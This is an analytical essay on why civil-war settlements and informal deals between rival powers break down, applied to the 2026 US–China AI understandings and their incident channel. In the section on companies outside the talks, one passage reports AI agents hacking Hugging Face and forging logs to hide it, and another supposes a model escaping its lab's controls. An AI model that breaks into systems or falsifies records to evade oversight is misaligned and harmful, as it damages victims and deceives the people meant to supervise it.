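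Dividing power among wartime groups has drawbacks even where it works. Bosnia's constitution reserved its presidency for Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, who could not run. Sharing power can also strengthen a leader who undermines the agreement. In 1999 Sierra Leone's peace accord offered Foday Sankoh, whose rebels had mutilated civilians, the vice presidency and control of the body overseeing the country's diamonds. He obstructed the accord until his arrest the following year. Rwanda's Arusha Accords, which also failed, had extensive power-sharing too. Hoddie regards such failures as exceptions, and in the data they are, but a mediator can't tell from an average whether a particular leader will undermine an agreement.

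### Raising the cost of a breach and reducing uncertainty

Mattes and Savun distinguish provisions that reduce fear, such as guarantees and power-sharing, from those that make a return to war harder, such as separating the two armies. In their 2009 analysis, the second kind reduced the chance of another civil war. This matches what Fortna found for demilitarized zones between states, which is reassuring because the two studies cover different kinds of war.

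These provisions don't require either side to believe the other's promises. An army that has pulled back 50 kilometers needs time to return, whatever its leaders intend. But a side planning an attack will try to avoid pulling back, so some of the apparent benefit may arise because only parties with peaceful plans agreed to pull back.

*Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (Mattes and Savun, 2010), their second study, focuses on information rather than commitment. Even after years of fighting, neither side may know how strong the other is, and this uncertainty can restart a war. In the invented example used for Fearon's problem, the prize is worth 10 points and each side loses 1 point by fighting. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 6 points from war, and 10 points can't be split to give both that much. If they learned that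 they were evenly matched, each would expect only 4 points from war, and any split that gave each side at least 4 would leave neither worse off than fighting.

Agreements can reduce this uncertainty by bringing in international monitors, or by requiring both sides to report their troops and weapons to a third party that checks the figures. The two sides have to trust the third party, but they don't need to publish anything. The reports can backfire if they reveal that one side is much weaker than its rival thought, since the rival may then ask for better terms.

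*Intrastate peace agreements and the durability of peace* assesses each agreement as a whole instead of testing features one by one. Using data from 1946 to 2010, it finds that an agreement's overall design quality significantly affects how long peace lasts, and that agreements designed to deal with every obstacle to cooperation do best. This approach makes sense for features that depend on each other, but it doesn't show negotiators which one to give up when they can't have them all.

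### Selection effects

Guarantees and peacekeepers are not assigned at random. Outsiders may prefer to guarantee agreements that look safe, which would make guarantees seem more useful than they are. But the parties may demand protection mainly where they expect trouble, which would make it seem less useful than it is.

Either effect can be large. Suppose 50 of 100 countries leaving a civil war are easy cases, with a 20% chance of renewed war, and the other 50 are hard cases, with a 60% chance. Peacekeepers halve the risk wherever they go, and the UN sends them to 40 of the hard cases and 10 of the easy ones. War returns in 13 of the 50 countries with peacekeepers and in 14 of the 50 without, so the peacekeepers seem to make almost no difference.

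Suppose peacekeepers have no effect, and the UN sends them to 40 easy cases and 10 hard ones. War returns in 14 of the countries with peacekeepers and 26 of those without, so they seem to cut the risk nearly in half.

To address the first worry, Walter repeated her analysis on only the 17 wars with formal talks, and guarantees still predicted success. She also found that security was usually the last and hardest issue in individual negotiations. If the deals would have held without guarantees, the parties should have signed and disarmed as soon as they had settled their political differences. Uganda's government and rebels agreed in December 1985 to share power and form a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and the parties never carried out the terms. This history is good evidence that the parties cared about guarantees, but weaker evidence about what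 guarantees achieve, since Britain and Canada may have stayed away from Uganda precisely because they expected the deal to fail.

Fortna checked whether strong ceasefires appeared after the easiest or the hardest wars. She found that states usually put more effort into ceasefires where peace was most difficult, so a simple comparison would understate their effect. Caplan cites work by Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti among the studies confirming hers. They compared countries that had received peacekeepers with otherwise similar countries that had not, and still found that peace lasted longer with peacekeepers.

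The research on power-sharing is less able to rule out the possibility that the leaders who agreed to share power were those who already wanted peace. Hartzell and Hoddie, like Mattes and Savun, mostly rely on statistical controls for factors such as the length and deadliness of the war, but no dataset records how sincere the leaders were. If power-sharing works partly as a costly signal, as Hoddie suggests, some of its benefit comes from revealing which leaders already wanted peace. A mediator who pressed the same terms on reluctant leaders would therefore achieve less.

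The studies' similar findings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the studies draw on many of the same wars. Hartzell and Hoddie's 2005 paper, for example, reused the 38 settlements from their 2003 paper. Reanalyzing the same cases can catch a statistical mistake, but it can't show that the result would hold in other cases.

*Sustaining the Peace After Civil War* (Mason, 2007) reports that peace is less likely to break down the longer it lasts, and concludes that outsiders should concentrate on the first few years. Peace may well get stronger with time, but sorting could also produce this pattern. Fragile agreements fail first, so those still standing after ten years would look safer even if none of them had changed.

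### Which features can work in confidence?

None of these studies compared public and confidential versions of the same feature, so whether a feature would be effective in a secret agreement has to be inferred from how it works. A feature can work in secret if it changes what the two parties can do or know. The IRA's disarmament, for example, was verified in secret, though this did less to reassure unionists. Features that rely on reputation are weaker in private, because a guarantor can back out of a secret promise without much embarrassment. Power-sharing usually requires laws and appointments that can't be kept secret.

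| Feature | Strength of the evidence | Can it work in confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party guarantee | Fairly strong, but the original study has only six guaranteed settlements | Partly; the parties must know about it, and a public promise is harder to drop |
| Peacekeeping | Strong for civil wars; several studies, some of which address selection | No |
| Demilitarized zone or separation of forces | Moderate; similar results for wars between states and civil wars | Partly; the terms can be private, but troop movements are visible |
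| Monitoring and verification | Moderate; hard to separate from other measures | Yes, if both sides trust the monitor |
| Joint commission | Moderate; rests mainly on one study of 48 ceasefires | Yes |
| Reporting military data to a third party | Limited | Yes |
| Military and territorial power-sharing | Moderate; several studies, but overlapping data and weak controls for sincerity | No |
| Political power-sharing | Mixed; studies disagree | No |
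| Economic power-sharing | Weak on its own; may help in combination | Rarely |

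## Do informal deals between rival powers break down in the same ways?

Much of the evidence on what makes agreements last comes from civil wars, and it may not apply to two nuclear-armed governments. Rival states don't disarm and then live under one government. A deal between them usually has two parties, while a civil war can have half a dozen armed groups. A state can also break its word without killing anyone, and no outsider can make a great power keep a promise.

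### Are civil wars too different?

The point about disarmament is the strongest, and Walter used it to explain why civil wars are harder to settle than wars between states. But some deals between states also require one side to give up a source of strength. In 2015, for example, Iran agreed to dismantle many of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

An informal deal between rival powers involves more people than the few who negotiate it, because others have to carry it out. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy needed the consent of Turkey's generals to keep a promise he had made to the Soviet Union, but he had not told the generals about the promise.

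Breaches between states are usually nonviolent, which makes them easier to forgive, and the informal understanding on SALT II survived years of accusations. But nonviolent breaches are also easier to hide or dispute. When hackers steal trade secrets from a country's companies, its government has to work out whether the other side ordered the attack, tolerated it or failed to prevent it, much as the victims of a bombing do.

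Outsiders have little power over great powers, so deals between these powers look less safe, given that most of the civil war talks without an outside guarantee in Walter's study failed. But great powers can at least punish each other, which a disarmed rebel army can't do to a government.

The skeptic is right that the situations differ, but the differences don't all favor states. Deals between states should be safer because both sides keep their armies, but more fragile because they have no enforcer. Four informal deals between rivals give some idea of how this works out.

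### Kennedy's secret promise on missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States had 15 of its own, called Jupiters, in Turkey. On October 27 Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They agreed that if the Soviets withdrew their missiles from Cuba, the United States would pledge not to invade the island and would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months", according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group in Washington. The promise about Turkey was secret, unlike the pledge not to invade.

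The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. He also tried to get the American promise in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed his letter back. Dobrynin (1962) reported to Moscow, in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, that Kennedy feared such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". Kennedy offered his word instead, named two other officials who could confirm the promise, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some troops from Thailand.

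Returning the letter also weakened Khrushchev's position. If the Americans had broken their promise, he could have revealed the deal, but they could have denied it because he had no document to prove it. They were already denying it. The president misled all three of his living predecessors about the deal, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023) lists only nine American officials who knew, not including Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Two of the nine, the secretaries of state and defense, told Congress there had been no deal.

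To keep the promise, American officials had to persuade Turkey to give up its Jupiters. They told Turkey and Italy, which also had the missiles, that they wanted to replace an obsolete weapon with modern submarines. Turkey's foreign minister agreed, but he said the military had the "final word", and the generals were reluctant. The United States won them over by canceling cuts in military aid and sending a missile submarine to visit a Turkish port. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on April 24, 1963, about four weeks late. The Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal did not know its real purpose, because the defense secretary had told him not to ask.

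A former Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, told his parliament about the deal in 1970, but Kennedy's advisers did not admit to it until 1988 and 1989. The secret lasted partly because there was a believable innocent explanation for removing the missiles. Anyone could watch trucks carry them away without learning why, and the State Department advised its allies not to block photographs. Many Italian officials and some US senators suspected a trade but couldn't prove it.

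The promise also required little sacrifice, since the missiles were outdated, and it had a clear end. The Soviets could find out whether the missiles were gone, and the president who made the promise was still in office when his officials finished removing them.

### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, mostly short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove those on surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its tactical bombs by about two-thirds. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises eight days later. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin repeated them for Russia, with slightly deeper cuts. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

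In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, Washington and Moscow each stated in public what they would do. There were no inspections, and neither side disclosed how many weapons it had to begin with. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one. Bush's advisers wanted to act quickly because they feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart.

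Large cuts followed. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the total American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper reduction than any treaty had achieved. By an unofficial estimate, the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991. Russia had about 1,480 in its active arsenal in mid-2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. The two figures may not count the same weapons, and Russia might have retired many of its weapons anyway to save money.

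Disagreements about compliance began early. Both countries had promised to move some warheads to "central storage". The Americans thought this meant sites far from the ships and aircraft that could use the warheads, while the Russians thought it meant any site run by the defense ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. In 1997 the two sides began exchanging figures on their cuts, but only as percentages, which meant little without a starting number. The exchanges stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

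The United States finished its cuts in 2003, after extending its deadline twice. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and was almost done. Six months later it announced it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which it now called a "goodwill" gesture. Sokov and Potter think Russia still completed the cuts over the next two or three years. In 2018 its foreign ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant". Russia's statements were therefore a poor guide to what it did with its weapons.

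Some of the American cuts are now at risk. The US Navy took its nuclear cruise missiles off its vessels by mid-1992 but kept the option of returning them to attack submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)*. It retired them by 2013, but in 2018 the Trump administration decided it wanted a new missile of this kind. The navy plans to field it by 2032, and a Senate committee's draft bill also recommends new ground-launched tactical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Those ground-launched weapons would reverse the simplest part of Bush's pledge.

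Supporters of the new missile accuse Russia of cheating. *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (Trachtenberg, 2026) argues that Russia was supposed to eliminate its ship-based tactical weapons and did not. A Russian general said in 2007 that the navy no longer deployed such weapons but could do so again "if necessary". Without inspections, neither side can prove its case.

### The Obama–Xi understanding on commercial hacking

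On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and two high-level working groups. The American threat of sanctions on Chinese officials and companies seemed to have helped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank.

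The promise was public but hard to check. It did not forbid ordinary spying, so whether a theft broke the rules depended on why the thief wanted the data. The word "knowingly" also gave each government an excuse if its hackers had acted on their own. Nobody was assigned to decide whether a breach had occurred, so intelligence agencies and private security firms made those judgments.

FireEye (2016), one of these firms, published the first detailed study in June 2016. It reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and found a sharp drop in attacks on American companies. But Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that the drop had begun a year before the announcement. The understanding therefore can't have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

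FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Fortune (2016) that several kinds of pressure had contributed. His firm publicly identified a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, American prosecutors charged five of its officers in 2014, and the threat of sanctions followed. A senior American official was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* raises the possibility that investigators were missing more of the attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers break into 100 companies a month and investigators notice 60. If the hackers become stealthier and investigators notice only 20, recorded attacks fall by two-thirds even though the hackers are stealing as much as before.

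The dispute became public in November 2018, when Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). But he also said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Both statements could be true if China had reduced its commercial spying without ending it.

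By then the United States had a new president. Morrison explains in *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* that the new administration had been investigating China's trade practices, including online theft, since August 2017. American officials therefore had more reason to publicize breaches than in 2016, when they were trying to make the understanding work. Joyce may still have been right, but it is hard to separate changes in China's behavior from changes in what Washington would tolerate.

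### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The text was long, detailed and public, but nobody signed it. The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment rather than a treaty, so the deal did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

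Iran had to do much of its part before it got sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) certified on January 16, 2016 that Iran had completed the required steps, and most sanctions ended that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018). The IAEA confirmed in all four of its 2017 reports that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

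Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal anyway. He had promised during his campaign to "dismantle the disastrous deal with Iran", and in January 2018 he gave European governments until mid-May to agree to fix its "terrible flaws". They did not, and he announced the withdrawal on May 8, according to *President Trump Withdraws the United States from the Iran Deal* (2018). Better monitoring could not have resolved his main objection, which was to the deal's terms. Colombia's current president similarly objects to the terms of the peace with the FARC.

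*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the way Obama made the Iran nuclear deal made it easier for Trump to leave. Congress had insisted on reviewing the deal, and bipartisan majorities voted against it. The deal survived those votes but lost legitimacy. This is a fair criticism, but a president who couldn't win a simple majority had no chance of winning the two-thirds of the Senate needed to ratify a treaty, so the realistic alternative to an unratified deal was a different deal or none.

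The Iran deal's lack of a waiting period for withdrawal may have mattered more than its lack of a Senate vote. Obama had not sent the Paris Agreement on climate change to the Senate either, but the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* points out that countries could not complete their withdrawal from it until November 2020, and Trump's officials intended to follow that procedure.

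The Stimson Center's *An Acute Power Imbalance Helped Doom the Iran Nuclear Deal* argues that the United States faced no real consequences for withdrawing from the deal, while renewed sanctions devastated Iran's economy. American law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying, which gave the deal's opponents a regular opportunity to challenge it.

The deal then broke down in stages. Iran kept applying the agreement's wider inspection rules until early 2021, but during 2022 it was expanding its uranium enrichment and stockpile, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023).

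### Which failures recur?

| | Turkey missiles | Nuclear Initiatives | Commercial hacking | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Remove missiles once | Destroy or store weapons over several years | Refrain from theft indefinitely | Iran limits its program; others keep sanctions off |
| Could the other side check? | Yes | Partly | Poorly | Yes, closely |
| New leader before the work was done? | No | Yes, in both countries | Yes, in the United States | Yes, in the United States |
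| Serious dispute over compliance? | No | Yes | Yes | Not over Iran's nuclear limits before 2018 |
| Result | Kept, four weeks late | Mostly carried out; some cuts at risk | Disputed | United States withdrew |

Three of the problems that damaged peace agreements also occur in informal deals between rival powers. A change of government ended the Iran deal, just as one had stalled Oslo. Vague terms led to disputes over compliance with the Nuclear Initiatives and the hacking understanding. Opponents at home turned the Iran deal into an election issue. Kennedy avoided such opposition by lying, and Bush by acting without Congress.

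A change of leader did not always end a deal, though. The Soviet Union dissolved within three months of Gorbachev's pledge, but Yeltsin adopted the pledge because Russia still wanted the cuts.

Unlike in some civil wars, violent spoilers did not bring down any of these deals, and no party attacked a rival that had just disarmed. Of the groups left out of the 1962 talks, the Turkish military could have done the most harm, and more aid was enough to satisfy it.

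These four cases illustrate how informal deals can fail, but not how often they do. They are famous cases, chosen because they are well documented and differ from one another, and three of the four concern nuclear weapons. Comparing promises within a single deal is somewhat more informative, because the governments and the political climate are the same. Iran completed its initial steps on time and under inspection, but the longer-term promise to keep sanctions off lasted less than two and a half years. Under the Nuclear Initiatives, both countries destroyed thousands of warheads, but the promise about storage led to a lasting dispute.

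Promises of one-time actions that the other side can observe therefore seem to survive best. They leave less for a successor to undo, and the parties don't have to keep trusting each other afterwards. But the promises that survived also required little sacrifice. The Jupiter missiles were obsolete, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed even deeper cuts in naval weapons than Bush announced. Governments may find it easy to promise a quick, visible action precisely when they no longer value what they are giving up.

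Larger datasets don't settle whether a formal treaty would have done better. Julian Nyarko found that American treaties last longer than executive agreements, which are binding deals that a president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. He measured this, according to Koremenos (2019), by how soon each agreement left the government's official list of treaties in force. But an agreement can leave such a list because the parties have fulfilled it, as Kennedy fulfilled his promise in six months. The list also never included unsigned political commitments like the Iran deal.

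New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. "Drastic" is even vaguer than "central storage", and a promise not to act is harder to verify than the removal of a missile. The deal's best feature was its short time limit, since a six-month promise is much less likely than an open-ended one to outlast the leaders who made it.

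## What could unravel a US–China understanding on AI?

Like the informal deals that ran into trouble, the AI understandings between the United States and China have vague terms, little monitoring and a heavy dependence on two leaders. But they also require very little of either government, so there are few commitments to break.

### What the two governments have agreed

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced an official channel on AI after meeting in California in November 2023, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. Officials used it once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay with humans. They signed nothing, but each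 government's published account of the meeting included the point.

Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, a Chinese view from Tsinghua University, Xiao (2026) calls the gap remarkable given how fast AI was advancing. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

The new dialogue began modestly. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York to discuss trade. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave AI one sentence in its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), saying that they "also held dialogues on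 AI-related issues".

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the seventh of which was an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent announced the understanding on humans in military decisions.

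### One deal, two accounts

| Understanding | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | How either side would demonstrate this |
| Dialogue (September 2026) | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; next meeting by November | "AI Dialogue"; next exchange in November | Agenda and regular participants |
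| Incident channel (September 2026) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens next |
| Military use of AI (November 2026) | Oral: humans always involved | Xi called for AI to stay under human control; nothing about military decisions | Which decisions, and what "involved" means |

The September accounts largely match, but they differ on what to call the technology. Berkowitz reported that the White House said both countries had agreed on "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows that each government wrote its own version of the deal.

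The Shenzhen accounts differ more. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reported this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the leaders. Xi may have accepted a general statement about human control that Bessent then described in military terms, but that is a guess. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

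Bessent himself also gave more than one version. In the CNBC interview that AsiaOne covered, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The US Navy's Phalanx gun can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The navy arguably breaks the first, broader version whenever it uses the gun this way, but the second probably doesn't cover it.

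The AI items also belong to a larger framework that the two governments seem to read differently. Both say they want a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based partly on fairness. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump had told reporters that same month that "whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). By Wang's reading, American efforts to stay ahead in AI could violate the framework. The United States and the Soviet Union also read Nixon and Brezhnev's Basic Principles Agreement differently, and each ended up accusing the other of breaking rules it had never accepted.

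### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, so both governments could count that conversation as the November exchange.

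One postponed meeting would not mean much, since diplomats often reschedule. It would be a worse sign if the dialogue still had no confirmed date or agenda by early 2027, because the Oslo process began to fail through missed deadlines and private talks about old promises.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, so AI will have to compete with trade for their time. AsiaOne's report mentions no plans for AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the United States had already stripped down the G20's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

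### Agencies with different jobs

Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States, but the Commerce Department controls chip exports. He had spoken publicly of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down and said everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions".

In June, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, separately accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its K3 model partly by distillation, which in this case means training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Bessent, the official in charge of cooperation, later floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

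Less is known about divisions in Beijing. Chen's sources thought He Lifeng might lead the AI talks, but that the job could also go to Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's technology policy. Reuters asked five Chinese bodies for comment, including the foreign and science ministries and the internet regulator, which gives some idea of how many have a stake. Xiao reports that a Chinese government database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then stopped its employees from using Claude.

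An official who tightens an export rule or publishes a security warning is doing an ordinary job, not committing sabotage, and these disputes were not about the incident channel. But people in the other capital may see one agency's decision as proof of the whole government's intentions. Kydd and Walter's model of trust predicts that this is especially likely when they believe that government's leader controls everything.

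Running the AI dialogue through the trade negotiators is also risky because it makes AI safety easy to trade for something else. Sheehan (2026) warns against this in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials offer more safety work only in return for looser chip controls, because a government that does safety work as a favor will do it half-heartedly.

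Such a bargain would also be hard to enforce. Once China had the chips, it could keep them and neglect the safety work. Washington would already have given up its leverage, as the FARC did by disarming first.

### Chip controls

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips. The rule covers overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, as AsiaOne reported. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue.

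The meeting went ahead anyway, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. So chip controls did not stop the leaders from talking, at least this time. The public statements don't show whether the controls made the Chinese less willing to share anything useful.

What happens next depends partly on why China wants the talks. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. If that was the main aim, the November rule removed one of China's reasons to cooperate. But according to Chen, Chinese officials had repeatedly told their American counterparts that the AI talks were important. They also have their own reasons to fear AI accidents.

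It is also unclear how much the controls hurt China. Chinese commentators say restrictions only speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get with a license, because China is trying to build its own. But he thinks China is probably many years behind.

Congress could write stricter controls into law. Many supporters of such a law would probably also favor an incident channel. But a law is harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule, so it would leave Trump with less to offer Xi.

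The AI understandings don't need Congress's approval, but Congress can make them hard to carry out. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government without special permission. It could restrict spending on an AI dialogue in the same way.

### Militaries and companies outside the talks

A treasury secretary announced the understanding on military AI, but the militaries would have to carry it out, and they may think they already comply. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room for weapons that choose some targets themselves.

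The record of talks between the US and Chinese militaries is not very encouraging. Since 1998 their officers have discussed safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue based partly on this model, because regular meetings with a narrow scope have survived years of rivalry. But China canceled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

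A quarrel that has nothing to do with AI could also lead either side to suspend an AI channel. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. Beijing might suspend the AI dialogue after an arms sale to Taiwan, for instance, because canceling a meeting lets it protest without giving up much.

AI companies did not negotiate the understandings either, although they would usually be the first to know about an accident. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide it, according to Chen. A government can't warn its rival about an incident like this until the company reports it. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because companies and universities understand the technology, but governments have to manage the crisis.

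### An accident that looks like an attack

The Hugging Face incident did not cause a crisis between the two countries. According to Xiao, an open-source Chinese model helped contain it. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether an American company had lost control of its software or the American government was using it as a weapon.

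An incident involving a Chinese model could look even more suspicious in Washington, where many people assume that the Communist Party controls Chinese companies. Bessent already talks of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it anywhere, so the attacker may have no connection to China.

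An incident channel should help, but it also makes incidents that come without a warning look more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 serious incidents are deliberate attacks and 80 are accidents. The government responsible sends a prompt warning in 60% of the accidents and, to disguise them, in 10% of the attacks. That leaves 50 incidents without a prompt warning, 18 of which are attacks, so the lack of a warning raises the probability of an attack from 20% to 36%.

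That makes 50 incidents with a warning, of which 2 are attacks, so a warning cuts the victim's suspicion from 20% to 4%. But 18 of the 50 incidents without a warning are attacks, so silence raises suspicion to 36%. Silence has this effect only because the channel exists. If a company hides an accident from its own government, that government can't send a warning, and the victim becomes more suspicious that it attacked.

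Officials are also unlikely to use a channel well if they first try it in an emergency. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* therefore recommends routine exchanges of technical information between incidents. It also recommends using different channels for clear cases of hostile action by the other government. Separating these cases is sensible, but it requires officials to know which kind of incident they are dealing with, and in the first hours they may not.

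Neither government has yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If one side expects a call about every rogue agent and the other plans to call only about disasters, the first smaller incident that goes unreported will look like a breach to the side that expected a call.

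### When the leaders change

Wang Yi calls the contact between Trump and Xi the most valuable strategic asset in the US–China relationship. If he is right, the relationship will lose much of its value when Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi has no term limit, so the United States will probably change leaders first.

The Biden-era channel is a partial precedent. It did not survive into Trump's second term, and the two governments agreed to replace it only 16 months into that term. But they held no further meeting in the eight months Biden remained president after the Geneva meeting, so the change of president can't be the only reason the channel lapsed. The talks may have been too unproductive for anyone to push to continue them.

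Working-level contacts would give a new president more to inherit. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That has yet to happen. A new administration could easily keep a phone line that officials use every month, but keeping the Shenzhen understanding would be harder because the new officials would first have to find out what Trump and Xi said.

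### What could each side check?

Promises about large computing sites would be the easiest to verify. A site that trains the most advanced models needs large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. But photographs don't show what the chips are doing, and a company can rent chips in another country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches to closing this gap. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programs that protect whistleblowers. Because the approaches are largely independent, a government would have to defeat several of them to cheat. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them.

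These methods would currently have nothing to check, because neither the September nor the November understanding limits computing power. Chip controls may also make the methods harder to use later, since a company that has obtained chips illegally has a reason to hide them from inspectors.

Incident notices are only partly verifiable, because a government can't spot a missing one unless it learns about the incident some other way. It will probably hear about an attack on its own power grid, but perhaps not about a dangerous model that escaped its controls inside a laboratory in the other country.

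Sharing test methods also creates a written record. Each side can read what it receives and judge its quality, but can't tell what the other has withheld.

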